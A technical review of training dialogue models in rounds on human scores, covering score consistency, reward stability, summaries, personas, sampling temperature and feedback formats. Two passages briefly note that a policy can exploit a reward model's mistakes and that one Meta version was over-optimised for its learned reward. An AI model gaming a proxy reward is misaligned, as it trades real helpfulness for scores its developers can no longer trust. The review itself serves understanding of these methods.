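# Training dialogue models in rounds on human teachers' scores: reliability of the scores and stability of the reward

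## The training loop and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In outline, chatbot developers take a language model that can already hold a conversation, record which of its replies people rate highly, and adjust the model to make similar replies more likely. The method suits goals that people can recognise but nobody can write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it among the steps that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

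Developers can collect human judgements just once, but some work in rounds. In each round, people talk with the newly trained model and judge its replies, and the developers then train it again. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, calls this practice "iterated" or "online" RLHF and describes it as effective but expensive and slow. Its appeal is that people judge the current model rather than an earlier version. It works only if people score consistently enough for a model to learn from them, and if a high score means the same thing in the tenth round as it did in the first.

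### Terms

The model under training is the *policy*. A *prompt* is the text it receives before it replies, which usually includes the earlier part of the conversation. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible replies. The software draws a reply from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

A *teacher* is a person who talks with the model, scores its replies, or does both. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) use the word this way in *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, while later papers tend to use rater, labeller, annotator or crowdworker. The *reward* is a number assigned to each reply, which training tries to increase. It can be the teacher's own score or the output of a *reward model*, a separate neural network that predicts how teachers would judge a reply.

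A *round* is one pass from fresh conversations to an updated policy, normally covering a large batch of judgements. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes this from a sequential setting, in which the policy changes after every judgement, and gives the resources needed to update a large model as the reason for working in batches. Li and colleagues add that if many people are talking with copies of the model at once, changing it after each reply would require synchronising all the copies.

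### One conversation through six stages

The conversation below is invented, and so are the scores.

The loop begins when a teacher, Ines, opens a chat with the current policy. Her boiler broke nine days ago, she has phoned her landlord twice, and she now wants to write to him without damaging their relationship before her lease comes up for renewal. The model drafts a full page that cites her rights as a tenant. Ines asks for something shorter that sounds less like a solicitor. This stage takes a policy and a person with something to ask, and produces a transcript.

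A summariser, which may be a person or another language model, reads the transcript and writes a short summary: the user wants a message to her landlord about a boiler that has been out for nine days, she has phoned twice, she wants to stay on good terms, and she found the first draft too long and too legal. A summary always leaves something out. This one omits the lease renewal, which no later stage can recover.

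Software then combines the summary, Ines's last message and any standing instructions for the model into the prompt, a fixed text that ends where the model has to reply. Ines will not answer that reply.

In the fourth stage, the software gives the policy the prompt and samples several replies, say four. Reply A is a friendly three-sentence message that asks for a repair date. Reply B is just as short but threatens to withhold the rent. Reply C is friendly and complete but twice as long as it needs to be. Reply D is short and polite but leaves out how long the boiler has been broken.

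A teacher now reads the prompt and the four replies and scores each reply from 1 to 7. The teacher may be Ines, or someone who has never seen her conversation and knows only the summary. Suppose A gets 6, B gets 2, C gets 5 and D gets 3.

The training algorithm uses the mean score, 4, as a baseline and subtracts it from each reply's score to get the reply's *advantage*, which is +2 for A, +1 for C, −1 for D and −2 for B. A *policy-gradient* step then changes the model's parameters to make replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable. Advantages further from zero have a stronger effect. Because the same parameters produce every reply, the update also affects replies to other prompts. The model may become slightly less inclined to threaten landlords, or slightly less inclined to write at length about anything. Many systems add a *KL penalty*,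 which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, often the policy before this training. Teachers begin the next round by talking to the updated policy.

### Direct scoring and learned rewards

Ines's case is an example of *direct scoring*, in which the teacher's scores go straight into the update. Li and colleagues used it for a question-answering bot, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) designed a version for systems that complete a task, such as booking cinema tickets. Their system receives one reward at the end of each dialogue, positive if the task succeeded and zero if it failed, with a small penalty for every turn. They wrote the algorithm for real users but used a simulated user in their training runs.

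Direct scoring requires a person to score every reply that the update uses. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Working with video games and simulated robots, they asked people to compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward model to the answers, and trained the policy on its output. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same design to a language model that summarises Reddit posts. They describe three steps that a developer can repeat: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, and train the policy against it. In practice, their own work did not follow a clean cycle because they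 kept revising the procedure as labels came in.

With a *learned reward*, the scoring stage has two steps. First, a teacher compares replies and might say only that reply A is better than reply B, which makes one *preference pair*. Second, the developers fit the reward model to many such pairs, which then gives a number to A, B, C and D and to the replies sampled for every other prompt, most of which no person will ever read.

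In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic on 137,000 prompts taken from people's conversations and another 369,000 written by a language model. Teachers had judged no replies to the model-written prompts, which made up nearly three quarters of the total. Using a reward model to score replies lets developers train on more prompts, but it adds a step between the teachers' judgments and the policy. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective", and a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes as readily as it learns from its correct predictions.

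### Three systems compared

Li and colleagues at Facebook AI Research built a small bot that answered questions about short stories or films by choosing from a list of possible answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic built a general assistant that crowdworkers could ask for help with any text-based task. The crowdworkers saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. For the part of the project that ran in rounds, Bai and colleagues gave the crowdworkers newly trained models roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons.

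The most recent of the three is also by far the most widely used. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Llama 3.1, one of Meta's general-purpose language models, and produced 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

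Each version went through the same cycle. The team filtered recent conversations for privacy and safety, thinned them out so that no topic or character dominated, and passed a sample to trained annotators, who ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. The team used those rankings to train reward models, which guided the training of the next version. The teacher's role is therefore split between users, who hold most of the conversations, and paid annotators, who do most of the judging. The team also recorded signals from users, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to keep chatting, but used them only as a secondary guide.

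After launch, the team tested each new version for a week on a random share of users. Seven of the eight versions raised both *engagement breadth*, which is how regularly people use the product, and *engagement depth*, which is how much they use it when they do. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, which the team had optimised too strongly for the learned reward. These are Meta's own figures for its own product, but randomised tests on live users are better evidence than most work in this area provides.

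They are evidence about engagement, however, and neither measure captures whether a reply was true or helped the user. Use could rise over a week in either case. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this, and contrast their aim with that of assistants built to be an "omnipotent oracle". Their choice also made the model worse at mathematics. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a standard set of problems, against 68.0% for the baseline Llama model. That may be acceptable for a chat companion, but "the loop worked" means something different at Meta than it would for an assistant giving medical or legal information.

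The table compares the three systems at each of the six stages. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient algorithms. DPO (direct preference optimisation) instead trains the policy on preference pairs.

| Stage | Li and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A scripted teacher asks questions in a simulator; in a separate experiment, crowdworkers comment on 10,000 answers | Crowdworkers chat with the assistant | Users chat with AI characters; annotators and internal testers do too |
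| Summary | None | None | None |
| Prompt | The question, with a story or a set of facts | The conversation so far, plus prompts written by a language model | A fixed part of a real conversation |
| Sampled replies | One answer per question | Two per turn for the crowdworker; new ones during training | Several per prompt |
| Teacher's scores | 1 or 0, used directly; in the crowdworker experiment, the researchers worked these out from known answers | Choice between two replies, used to fit a reward model | Ranking of pairs, used to fit reward models |
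| Update | REINFORCE, among other methods; repeated rounds in the simulator only | PPO with a very small KL penalty | Online DPO, later GRPO |

The six-stage loop is a composite. None of these systems has a summary stage, and the one that used direct scoring did not combine it with live human scores over several rounds. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes another cycle, for agents that carry out requests such as building a tower. It evaluates each new agent before the next round, a step the six stages leave out. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a nightly loop on small models with simulated users, but without a policy gradient. A finding about one stage of one system may not carry over to the whole loop. In particular, results on reward models do not automatically apply to a developer who uses teachers'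 scores directly.

### Consistency and stability

*Consistency* is an assumption about the teachers' scores. Write x for the prompt, y for the reply and s for the score that a teacher gives. The loop treats the score as

s = m(x, y) + e

where m(x, y) depends on nothing except the prompt and the reply, and e is an error that averages to zero, whoever does the scoring and whenever they do it. In plain words, the same reply in the same context gets the same score, apart from random error that evens out. Reply A might get a 6 from one teacher and a 5 from another, or a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Friday from the same person. With enough scores, the average settles on m.

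The assumption fails if one teacher marks everything a point higher than her colleagues, if another marks down long replies, or if reply D gains a point because it appeared right after reply B. Researchers look for such failures by measuring *inter-rater agreement*, how often different teachers give the same judgement on the same item, and *intra-rater consistency*, how often one teacher repeats a judgement when shown the same or an equivalent item again.

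Random error alone does not break the assumption, even in large amounts. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated tasks, the scripted teacher randomly withheld the reward for a correct answer half of the time, but each correct answer still had an average score of one half and each wrong answer an average of zero. When teachers compare replies instead of scoring them, the corresponding assumption is that the chance of a teacher preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the prompt and the two replies. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

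Consistent scores can still be wrong. If every teacher gives a confident falsehood a 6 every time, the scores fully meet the definition of reliability, and the policy will learn to produce confident falsehoods.

*Stability* is an assumption about the reward over time. Let q(x, y) be the quality of a reply by whatever standard the developer cares about, and let r_t be the reward in round t. Stability holds if the replies that earn a given reward v have the same average quality in every round:

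E[q | r_t = v] = g(v) for every round t

where E stands for the average and g is a single increasing function that does not change between rounds. If a reward of 5 went to replies as good as C in round 1, it should go to replies as good as C in round 10.

The standard for scoring replies can change when developers refit the reward model, as Bai and colleagues did each round, when they hire new teachers, or when existing teachers get used to better replies and mark harder. Even if the standard stays the same, the policy can move towards kinds of reply that were absent from the reward model's training data, where its output may be badly wrong. Designers have long known about at least part of this problem. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods partly because they expected the reward function to change during training.

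A reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero, so only the gap between two rewards has a meaning. In Bai and colleagues' formula, a gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a teacher prefers the higher-scoring reply, and adding 10 to every reward would not change any of these predictions. They call the scores "not directly meaningful". Developers therefore have to fix the scale by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, while Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Without such a convention, developers cannot compare a reward of 5 from one reward model with a reward of 5 from its successor.

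The effect of an unstable reward depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose that by round 10 the teachers have become stricter and mark everything one point lower, so that Ines's four replies get 5, 1, 4 and 2. The mean falls to 3, but the advantages and the update stay the same. The lower scores would mislead the developer only if they tracked the average score as a sign of progress or pooled old and new scores in one dataset. If the teachers have instead become stricter only about length, C's score drops while A keeps its 6. The advantages change, and the policy learns something different from the same four replies.

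## From conversation to training prompts

To turn a conversation into a prompt, the developer can copy everything up to a chosen turn, summarize the earlier turns, or add notes on what the same user has wanted in other conversations. This choice determines what information the policy has when it replies, and therefore whether a low score reflects a poor reply or missing information in the prompt.

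### Full histories, summaries and personas

The simplest prompt is the whole conversation up to the latest user message. If x1, x2, ... are the user's messages and y1, y2, ... are the model's replies, the prompt at turn H is the sequence x1, y1, ..., xH. Training then changes only how the model writes yH. Nie and colleagues build their prompts this way, with the character's instructions in front. Because the conversation is fixed, they don't have to simulate what the user would have said next. Their annotators read the same character description and history before judging a reply, so they have nearly the same information as the model.

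A full history also contains the habits of the model that wrote the earlier replies. Nie and colleagues noticed this when trying to reduce emojis. They removed emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them directly, but after 120 training steps the average number per reply had still risen from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that the policy copies the style of earlier turns, and they now also remove overused phrases and broken formatting from the prompts. The experiment does not quite prove copying, because the reward model may have given higher scores to a chatty tone, which tends to include emojis. Training on prompts without emojis would have been a more direct test.

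The usual reason for summarising long conversations is that they take a lot of compute to process and can exceed the length a model accepts. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a compactor rewrites the history when it reaches a set fraction of the limit, and the system uses the shorter version for every later reply. The paper's benchmark tests whether side constraints, the conditions that come with a main request, survive the rewriting and whether the model then follows them. The compactor is responsible only for constraints lost in the rewriting, not for those the model later fails to follow.

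Losses also build up when a system compresses a history that already contains a summary, as *You don't need long context* (2026) points out. The paper proposes keeping every message and giving the model a tool for looking things up. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) instead proposes keeping a separate compressed memory for each thread of the conversation and revising it when the user returns to that thread. Both proposals concern models in use, but a developer who trains on summaries could also keep the transcripts and check the summaries against them.

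A *persona* is a short description of what a user tends to want, based on past conversations. It normally accompanies the current conversation rather than replacing it. Ines's persona might include her preference for short drafts in plain language. That could have spared her the page-long first draft about her rights, but the model would still need the current conversation to learn that her boiler was broken.

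### When the summary drops a constraint

Suppose Ines had also told the model in her first message not to ask for a repair date, because her landlord took offence the last time she pressed him for one. The summary leaves this out. The policy receives the summary and produces the same four replies as before, including reply A, which asks for a date.

A teacher who has read only the summary gives reply A the top score. Ines remembers the whole conversation and gives it a 2, because it asks for a date, which she had asked the model not to do. The other three replies happen not to ask for one, so she gives them the same scores as the first teacher did.

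| Reply | Score from the summary alone | Advantage | Ines's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, friendly, asks for a date | 6 | +2 | 2 | −1 |
| B: short, threatens to withhold rent | 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| C: friendly, twice as long as necessary | 5 | +1 | 5 | +2 |
| D: short, omits how long the boiler has been broken | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

With Ines's scores, the update discourages A as strongly as the reply that threatens to withhold the rent, and it encourages the overlong reply most. The policy cannot learn to respect Ines's condition, because the prompt doesn't mention it or anything else that distinguishes her from a tenant who would be glad to ask for a date. It can only learn something general, such as to avoid asking landlords for dates or to write longer messages.

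Neither teacher made a mistake, but the consistency assumption fails, because Ines's score depends on the full conversation h and not just on the prompt x. Training over many conversations therefore favours replies with a high value of

E[m(h, y) | x]

which is the average score of reply y across all the conversations that could have produced the prompt x.

This averaging limits the damage when the missing condition is rare. Suppose a fraction p of the conversations behind this prompt included a request not to ask for a date. Reply A then averages 6 − 4p, while C always gets 5, so A is better if p is below one quarter. At p = 0.1, A averages 5.6. A policy given the condition would choose A for most users and C for the rest, averaging 5.9. The difference of 0.3 arises because the summary omits the condition, and more scoring will not remove it. With only a few scores, the policy may not even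 learn that A is better on average.

The developer could show the teacher only what the policy saw. The scores would then be fair to the policy, but they would no longer show that real users were getting messages they had asked the model not to write. Giving both the teacher and the policy the full history avoids the problem when the history fits in the prompt. Otherwise, the teacher could flag any reply that breaks a condition missing from the prompt, and the developer could fix the summary and sample a new reply.

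A similar mismatch arises when the training signal comes from later events. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on what programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually left in their files after the model had made a suggestion. That code often included lines that went far beyond what the programmer needed at the time, so the team used another language model to cut each example back to the immediate step. With the whole system in place, programmers accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%, but this does not show how much the trimming contributed.

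### Training a summariser to keep what matters

A developer can also train the summariser. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trains one to keep a running summary within a strict length limit. At each turn, the summariser reads its previous summary and the latest exchange, then writes a new summary. It has no access to older turns, so any detail it drops is lost unless the user repeats it. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, uses the summary to answer questions or talk to the user.

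The summariser learns little if it is rewarded only for the final outcome. If the assistant breaks Ines's condition at turn 12, the outcome does not show that the summary dropped it at turn 3. Jeong and colleagues therefore add two rewards at every update. Both come from a critic, a language model they trained beforehand to estimate how probable a piece of text is.

The reward for *predictive sufficiency* measures how much the summary helps the critic predict something that matters later, such as the answers to questions about a document or a description of the user's goals and constraints. If z is the summary and Y is that target text, the reward is

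[log q(Y | z) − log q(Y | no summary)] / length of Y

where q is the critic's estimate of probability. Subtracting the second term prevents the summariser from earning credit for targets that are easy to guess anyway. If Y includes Ines's condition, a summary that keeps it makes Y more probable and earns a higher reward.

A summary could score well on this measure and still contain plausible but invented details. The reward for *recursive consistency* discourages them by measuring how much more probable the summary's words become when the critic is given the previous summary and the latest exchange. That material doesn't make an invented detail more probable, so the detail adds nothing to the reward or lowers it.

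Jeong and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, using a summary lowers the expected task reward by at most a constant times the square root of the most task-relevant information missing from it at any point. If each update loses at most ε of that information, t updates lose at most tε. This is an upper bound, but it explains why losing a little information at every turn can matter in a long conversation.

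The first test of MaxIM used scientific papers. The summariser read each paper in pieces of 500 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and could keep no more than 500 tokens of summary. Another model then answered multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone, with a penalty for wrong guesses. Summaries from MaxIM scored 66.4%, compared with 54.4% for a summariser trained only on the final outcome and 31.3% for one given instructions but no further training. On questions about early parts of the paper, the scores were 48.6%, 32.2% and 17.4% respectively.

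The gains in conversation were much smaller. Jeong and colleagues used simulated users modelled on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The assistant saw the summary, the previous exchange and the user's new message, and a language model rated the user's satisfaction out of 10. Without a summary, the assistant averaged 8.58. MaxIM's summaries raised this by a negligible 0.05, while summaries from the outcome-only method lowered it by 0.30. In conversations of ten turns or more, MaxIM raised the rating for respecting the user's preferences and constraints by 0.30.

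The drop is the more useful result because it shows that checking a summary only at the end of a conversation can miss errors that have already affected several replies. The outcome-only summariser had learned to describe the user accurately by then, scoring 8.79 out of 10 against MaxIM's 9.00, but its earlier summaries made the assistant worse. No human teacher took part in these tests. The main comparison was with an assistant that had no summary, so the tests do not show whether a good summary can replace the full transcript. The summaries also went to a fixed assistant and were not used as prompts for training one.

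### Personas and feedback from real users

The most detailed attempt to build prompts from personas also uses WildChat. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) call their method reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They gave a language model each user's past messages and asked it to list up to five points about how that user likes an assistant to respond. They kept only English conversations and users with three to 100 conversations.

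Users' preferences varied enough to make this worthwhile. In a sample of 5,000 users, 49.9% preferred full answers and 36.0% preferred concise ones, so a policy trained on the most common preference would annoy more than a third of them. Some users also wanted different things in different settings, such as step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and quick answers to everyday questions, and five points leave little room for such differences.

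Jin and colleagues also looked for feedback in the messages themselves. They used GPT-4o to sort the follow-up messages in WildChat's roughly one million conversations and found that 26.51% of all user messages were "re-attempts with feedback", in which the user repeats an earlier request with a correction or clarification. After the fifth turn, the share was 83.15%. Only 1.25% of messages expressed satisfaction, partly because satisfied users tend to leave.

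The 26.51% figure is a better estimate of how often people rework a request than of how often they complain about a reply. The classifier's prompt contained the user's first request and the later message, but not the model's reply in between. In one of the examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world and then asks how different social classes see it, which could just as well be a new question.

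RLHI uses this feedback to make preference pairs. A language model rewrites the original reply in light of the user's comment, and training favours the rewrite over the original. Both replies follow the same prompt, which ends before the comment. If the comment reflects a lasting taste, such as a liking for statistics, the policy may be able to predict it from the persona. But if the comment contains a new fact, training favours a reply that depends on information the policy did not have, as with Ines's missing condition.

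For requests without feedback, Jin and colleagues sampled 64 replies and used a reward model with access to the persona to pick the best and the worst. They trained with DPO on requests both with and without feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they also replaced its replies in the transcripts with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The users' comments therefore refer to replies that are no longer in the transcripts, so a request for something shorter may now follow a reply that is already short.

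Filtering mattered a lot with data this noisy. On an evaluation that asked a language model to judge replies as the user would, training on rewrites raised the score by 23.4 points with quality filters and 2.5 without them. The personas also helped. Replies from the model trained on rewrites beat ChatGPT's original replies on personalisation in 54.6% of comparisons, and in 62.5% when the model also had the persona in its prompt. However, the judge built its own persona with the same instructions the team had used for training, so these win rates partly measure how well the replies fit that kind of description. Ten human participants preferred the models trained with the two versions of RLHI to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

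All of this used a fixed dataset. No user talked to the trained model and supplied feedback for another round. Jin and colleagues expect a continuously updated model to do much better, but they did not test one.

### Earlier turns from an older policy

Conversations go out of date as the policy changes. In Ines's transcript, an older policy wrote a page full of legal language and she asked for something shorter. Training on that transcript teaches the new policy how to recover from a bad first draft. If the new policy already writes short drafts, that situation will be rare. Others will come up instead, such as a user who wants more detail, and the old transcripts may contain few examples of those.

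This is *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs a model receives in training and in use. In dialogue, the policy helps create this difference because its earlier replies become part of its later prompts. A policy can do very well on the last turn of old conversations but badly in the conversations it produces itself.

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) made this argument against training only on the last turn and tested it with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. A larger model played the user in conversations of up to five turns. In one setup, the policy wrote new final replies to histories from an existing dataset. In another, the current policy and the simulated user also generated the histories. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the original model, for three training algorithms.

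| Algorithm | Dataset histories, average of five turns | Current histories, average of five turns | Dataset histories, fifth turn | Current histories, fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 44.3 | 48.0 | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| DPO | 51.6 | 53.7 | 48.8 | 52.4 |
| REBEL | 51.5 | 54.2 | 48.4 | 57.8 |

Current histories gave better results with every algorithm. Most of the differences are modest for a test with 500 conversations, where chance could move a single figure by two points or more, but REBEL's 9.4-point gap at the fifth turn is hard to attribute to chance. The effect was weaker when Gao and colleagues fixed the user's questions in advance. On conversations from Anthropic's dataset, REBEL won 79.6% of comparisons with dataset histories and 80.2% with current ones. That makes sense, since the user's questions could not change in response to the new policy.

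Their own method, REFUEL, picks a turn, samples two replies, continues both conversations to the end with the current policy, and trains on the difference between the final rewards. After two iterations, it won 58.6% of comparisons at the fifth turn. With human teachers, someone would have to carry on both versions of every conversation. This is a strong practical reason to keep the history fixed and train on one reply.

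Working in rounds is a less demanding compromise, because each new version of the model produces new conversations to freeze. To test how much the freshness matters, Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model once on *near-policy prompts*, taken from conversations with the latest version, and once on prompts from earlier versions. In a randomised test on live users, the model trained on near-policy prompts achieved 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth than the other.

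The gain in depth is more than half as large as the biggest gain from any new version of the model, and only the prompts differed. This is good evidence for using recent conversations, but weaker evidence that covariate shift explains the gain. Newer conversations may also have covered different topics or involved different users, and the test cannot separate those effects from the change in the model's earlier replies. Near-policy prompts still come from the previous version of the model, and the policy moves away from them as soon as training starts, so a large update can bring the mismatch back within a single round.

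### Selecting the prompts

Meta's characters produce far more conversations than the team can use. After applying the privacy and safety filters, Nie and colleagues convert each remaining prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then group the embeddings into clusters and discard near-duplicate prompts.

The team then adjusts the mix of prompts. At least 10% must come from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter, and no character, however popular, may supply more than 3% of the conversations. The team also balances language, region, conversation length and the user's purpose, either to match real traffic or to reach a set target. These rules conflict with the reason for using near-policy prompts, because the more the team reshapes the sample, the less it resembles the conversations the model actually has.

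Finally, the team looks for prompts on which the model can still improve. When Nie and colleagues picked the prompts with the lowest average reward, role-play and romantic conversations appeared at four times their normal rate, because the reward model gave lower scores to longer conversations.

This can happen because the reward model's arbitrary zero can differ between prompts, which shifts a prompt's average reward but not the spread of rewards among its replies. Nie and colleagues therefore favour prompts whose replies vary most in reward, although their method description still lists low scores as an alternative criterion. Ines's four original scores, 6, 2, 5 and 3, have a mean of 4 and a variance of 2.5. A prompt with scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3 has a lower mean but a variance of only 0.25. The variance rule selects Ines's prompt, which gives the update a larger difference between good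 and bad replies to use.

Jin and colleagues treated a wide spread as a warning. They discarded preference pairs with a reward gap above 1, reasoning that large gaps often come from prompts that can be interpreted in several ways. Both readings of a wide spread are plausible, and neither team reports testing its rule in isolation. Ambiguous prompts are a greater risk for a developer who works from summaries. If a prompt has lost one of the user's conditions, the model has to guess what the user wanted, and its replies may differ widely. A rule that favours high variance would select more of these prompts.

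## Sampling replies and turning human scores into a reward

The update uses advantages, which compare the replies to one prompt with each other, so the replies must differ in quality and the scores must capture those differences.

### Temperature and replies that are all alike

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability p(v) to every possible next token v, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how varied the draws are. It replaces each probability with

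p(v)^(1/T)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 turns them into 78%, 20% and 2%, and 2 turns them into 47%, 33% and 19%. At the extremes, as *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) explains, a temperature close to zero always selects the most probable token and a very high one makes all tokens almost equally likely.

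At a low temperature, Ines's four replies might all be versions of reply A, the short friendly message. If a teacher gives each a 6, the mean is 6, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *LEEPS* (2026), a paper on choosing prompts for reinforcement learning, calls this a *zero-variance group*.

Such groups become more common as the policy improves, especially with yes-or-no scores. If each reply passes with probability a, the chance that all G replies get the same verdict is a^G + (1 − a)^G. At a 90% pass rate, identical verdicts waste 66% of prompts with four replies each, 43% with eight and 19% with sixteen.

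Near-identical replies can harm training when a human scores them. A teacher who reads four versions of the same reply might give them 6, 5, 6 and 5. The advantages are then +0.5 and −0.5, and the update reflects only the teacher's random error.

Raising the temperature makes replies more varied, but that alone may not produce a better policy. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains models that can act or abstain, raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for longer. Zero-variance groups fell from about 15 in 16 to about 3 in 16, yet results on unseen data stayed in the same range. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) mixes temperatures within a group, for example 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, to get some safe replies and some unusual ones. There is no reliable rule for choosing a single value. According to *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control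 in RLVR* (2025), developers mostly use trial and error, and the best temperature early in training may not be the best one later.

Developers who are collecting preference pairs for a reward model can also add variety by including replies that don't come from the current policy. Stiennon and colleagues mixed the current policy's summaries with summaries from the initial policy, other baseline models and human writers. Nie and colleagues sample from a pool of models or have a model rewrite a reply. They then discard pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model cannot learn to rely on those features.

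### What each form of feedback tells the learner

The table shows six forms of feedback applied to Ines's replies. Reply B threatens to withhold the rent, C is friendly but twice as long as necessary, and D leaves out how long the boiler has been broken.

| Form | Example | What the learner gets | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | A and C pass, B and D fail | Which replies meet a standard | Teachers set the standard at different levels |
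| Numerical scale | A 6, C 5, D 3, B 2 | An order and a rough idea of the gaps | Harshness, leniency, too many top marks |
| Preference pair | A is better than C | The order of two replies | Near-random choices between similar replies |
| Ranking | A, C, D, B | The order of all six possible pairs | One misplaced reply can corrupt three pairs |
| Written comment | "C is fine but far too long" | A reason | Vague or mixed comments |
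| Rewrite | C, cut to half its length | An example of a better reply | Limits of the teacher's own writing |

A rating constrains the reward more than a comparison does. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises a rating as an equation in which the reward equals the teacher's number. A preference for A over C requires only that A's reward be higher, so rewards of 6 and 5 would satisfy it as well as 6 and 1. Some developers recover part of the missing information by asking whether a reply is slightly, moderately or significantly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that these developers then lose much of that information by fitting the graded answers with a formula designed for two outcomes. It instead uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, and reports consistent improvements.

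Comments carry the most information, and reducing them to a single number loses most of it. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a correct but redundant reply and a compact one full of typos, which might both get 0.8 although they need opposite corrections. They instead place the comment before the prompt and train the model to reproduce the reply that received it. After training, the developer puts a favourable comment there, and the model generates the kind of reply that would receive it. In pilot experiments this matched or beat methods that use numerical rewards, but it replaces the scoring step of the loop.

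A rewrite fits into the loop more easily. The developer can use it as the better reply in a preference pair or, as *RLHF-Blender* (2023) suggests for demonstrations, train the policy to imitate it directly. Nie and colleagues have annotators rank pairs, rewrite poor replies and answer specific questions, which always include whether the reply refused a harmless request and whether it repeated a stock pattern.

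### Harsh and lenient teachers

To see what harshness does to a score, add a term for it to the earlier formula:

s = m(x, y) + b_k + e

Here b_k is teacher k's personal offset, which is negative for a harsh teacher. If the same teacher judges replies a and b, the difference between her scores is

m(x, a) + b_k − m(x, b) − b_k = m(x, a) − m(x, b)

apart from random error. The offset cancels. A lenient teacher who gives A a 6 and C a 5 has the same preference as a colleague who is two points harsher and gives them 4 and 3.

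Now suppose the developer has the harsh teacher score only A and the lenient one score only C. The pooled data contain a 4 for A and a 5 for C, so the update favours C, the overlong reply. Assigning replies to teachers at random would make the offsets average out over many prompts, but would add noise. It would not help if the harsh teacher scored all the housing questions and the developer compared scores across subjects.

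Giving all four replies to one teacher also solves the problem, because subtracting the group's mean removes her offset. This works less well near the ends of the scale. A teacher two points harsher would have to give reply B a 0, but the scale stops at 1. She gives both B and D a 1, so her scores no longer distinguish a threat from an omission.

In the best-controlled study of ratings against pairwise comparisons, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each category of painting. The experts' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, though some of this spread may reflect the different paintings they saw. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on 28.7% of the same pairs when the researchers inferred the preferences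 from their ratings.

Comparisons improved agreement, but they took the experts about 108 hours, while ratings took about 7. A single comparison took about as long as a single rating, but there were many more pairs to compare than paintings to rate. Similarly, in dialogue, eight replies need eight ratings but form 28 pairs.

Pairwise choices also differ from ratings in ways that personal offsets cannot explain. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise choices for the same replies from a language model. In 58% of 500 comparisons, people's choices did not match the order implied by the ratings. This figure overstates the conflict because a tie in one format and a preference in the other counted as a mismatch, and people often gave the top score of 7, which produces ties. The mismatched replies also tended to be closer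 in quality.

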